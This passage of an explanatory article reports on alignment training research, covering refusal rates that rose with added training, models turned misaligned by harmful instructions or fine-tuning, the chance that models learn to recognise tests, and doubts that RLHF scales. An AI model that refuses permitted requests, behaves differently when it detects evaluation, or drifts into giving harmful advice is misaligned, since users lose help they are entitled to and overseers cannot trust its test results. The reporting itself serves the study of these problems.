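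Anthropic has since found other ways to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Better-written replies in the training data helped consistently, and so did simple additions such as tool descriptions, even when the model did not use the tools. These descriptions may help by making training conversations look more like an agent's working environment. Documents about Claude's principles, supervised examples and varied reinforcement learning each reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar tests that tempt the model to do wrong.

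### What the added training costs and how well it lasts

The model with OpenAI's added training refused more often than the one without it. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where declining is sometimes the right response. The model with the added training still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, so refusals do not explain the whole improvement. It also did at least as well on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

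Ordinary users may benefit less than the headline figure suggests. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on data from real use, compared with 9.1 overall. These evaluations also make it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise tests, though they don't rule it out.

The added training also offered some protection against instructions like those that changed Grok. When the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with the added training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. That model responded just as well to instructions to be a careful adviser, so the training had not made it ignore its operator.

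The model with the added training also seemed to hold up better under harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, a model without the added training did worse on health questions, and its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36. The score of the model with the added training fell by 0.08 on the general test, but by nearly as much as the other model's on one of the health tests. This comparison is less informative because the model without the added training had not been through any reinforcement learning. The difference may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits, and the travel company could not count on such protection.

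### Whether the method can keep up

Good behaviour is also reassuring only if the training causes it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October 2026 METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training. If so, today's low risk is weak evidence that more capable models with the same training would also be low-risk.

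That month Christiano told reporters that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit. He also predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a better result from a worse one. A rater can look up a dose of paracetamol, but would struggle to compare two plans for training a new AI system that no human expert fully understands.

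AI judges could help with this, but someone would still need a reason to trust the judges. Several groups are working on alternatives to RLHF, and Christiano said it is unclear which will succeed or when. He put the chance of success for the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded, closer to 10% than to 50%.
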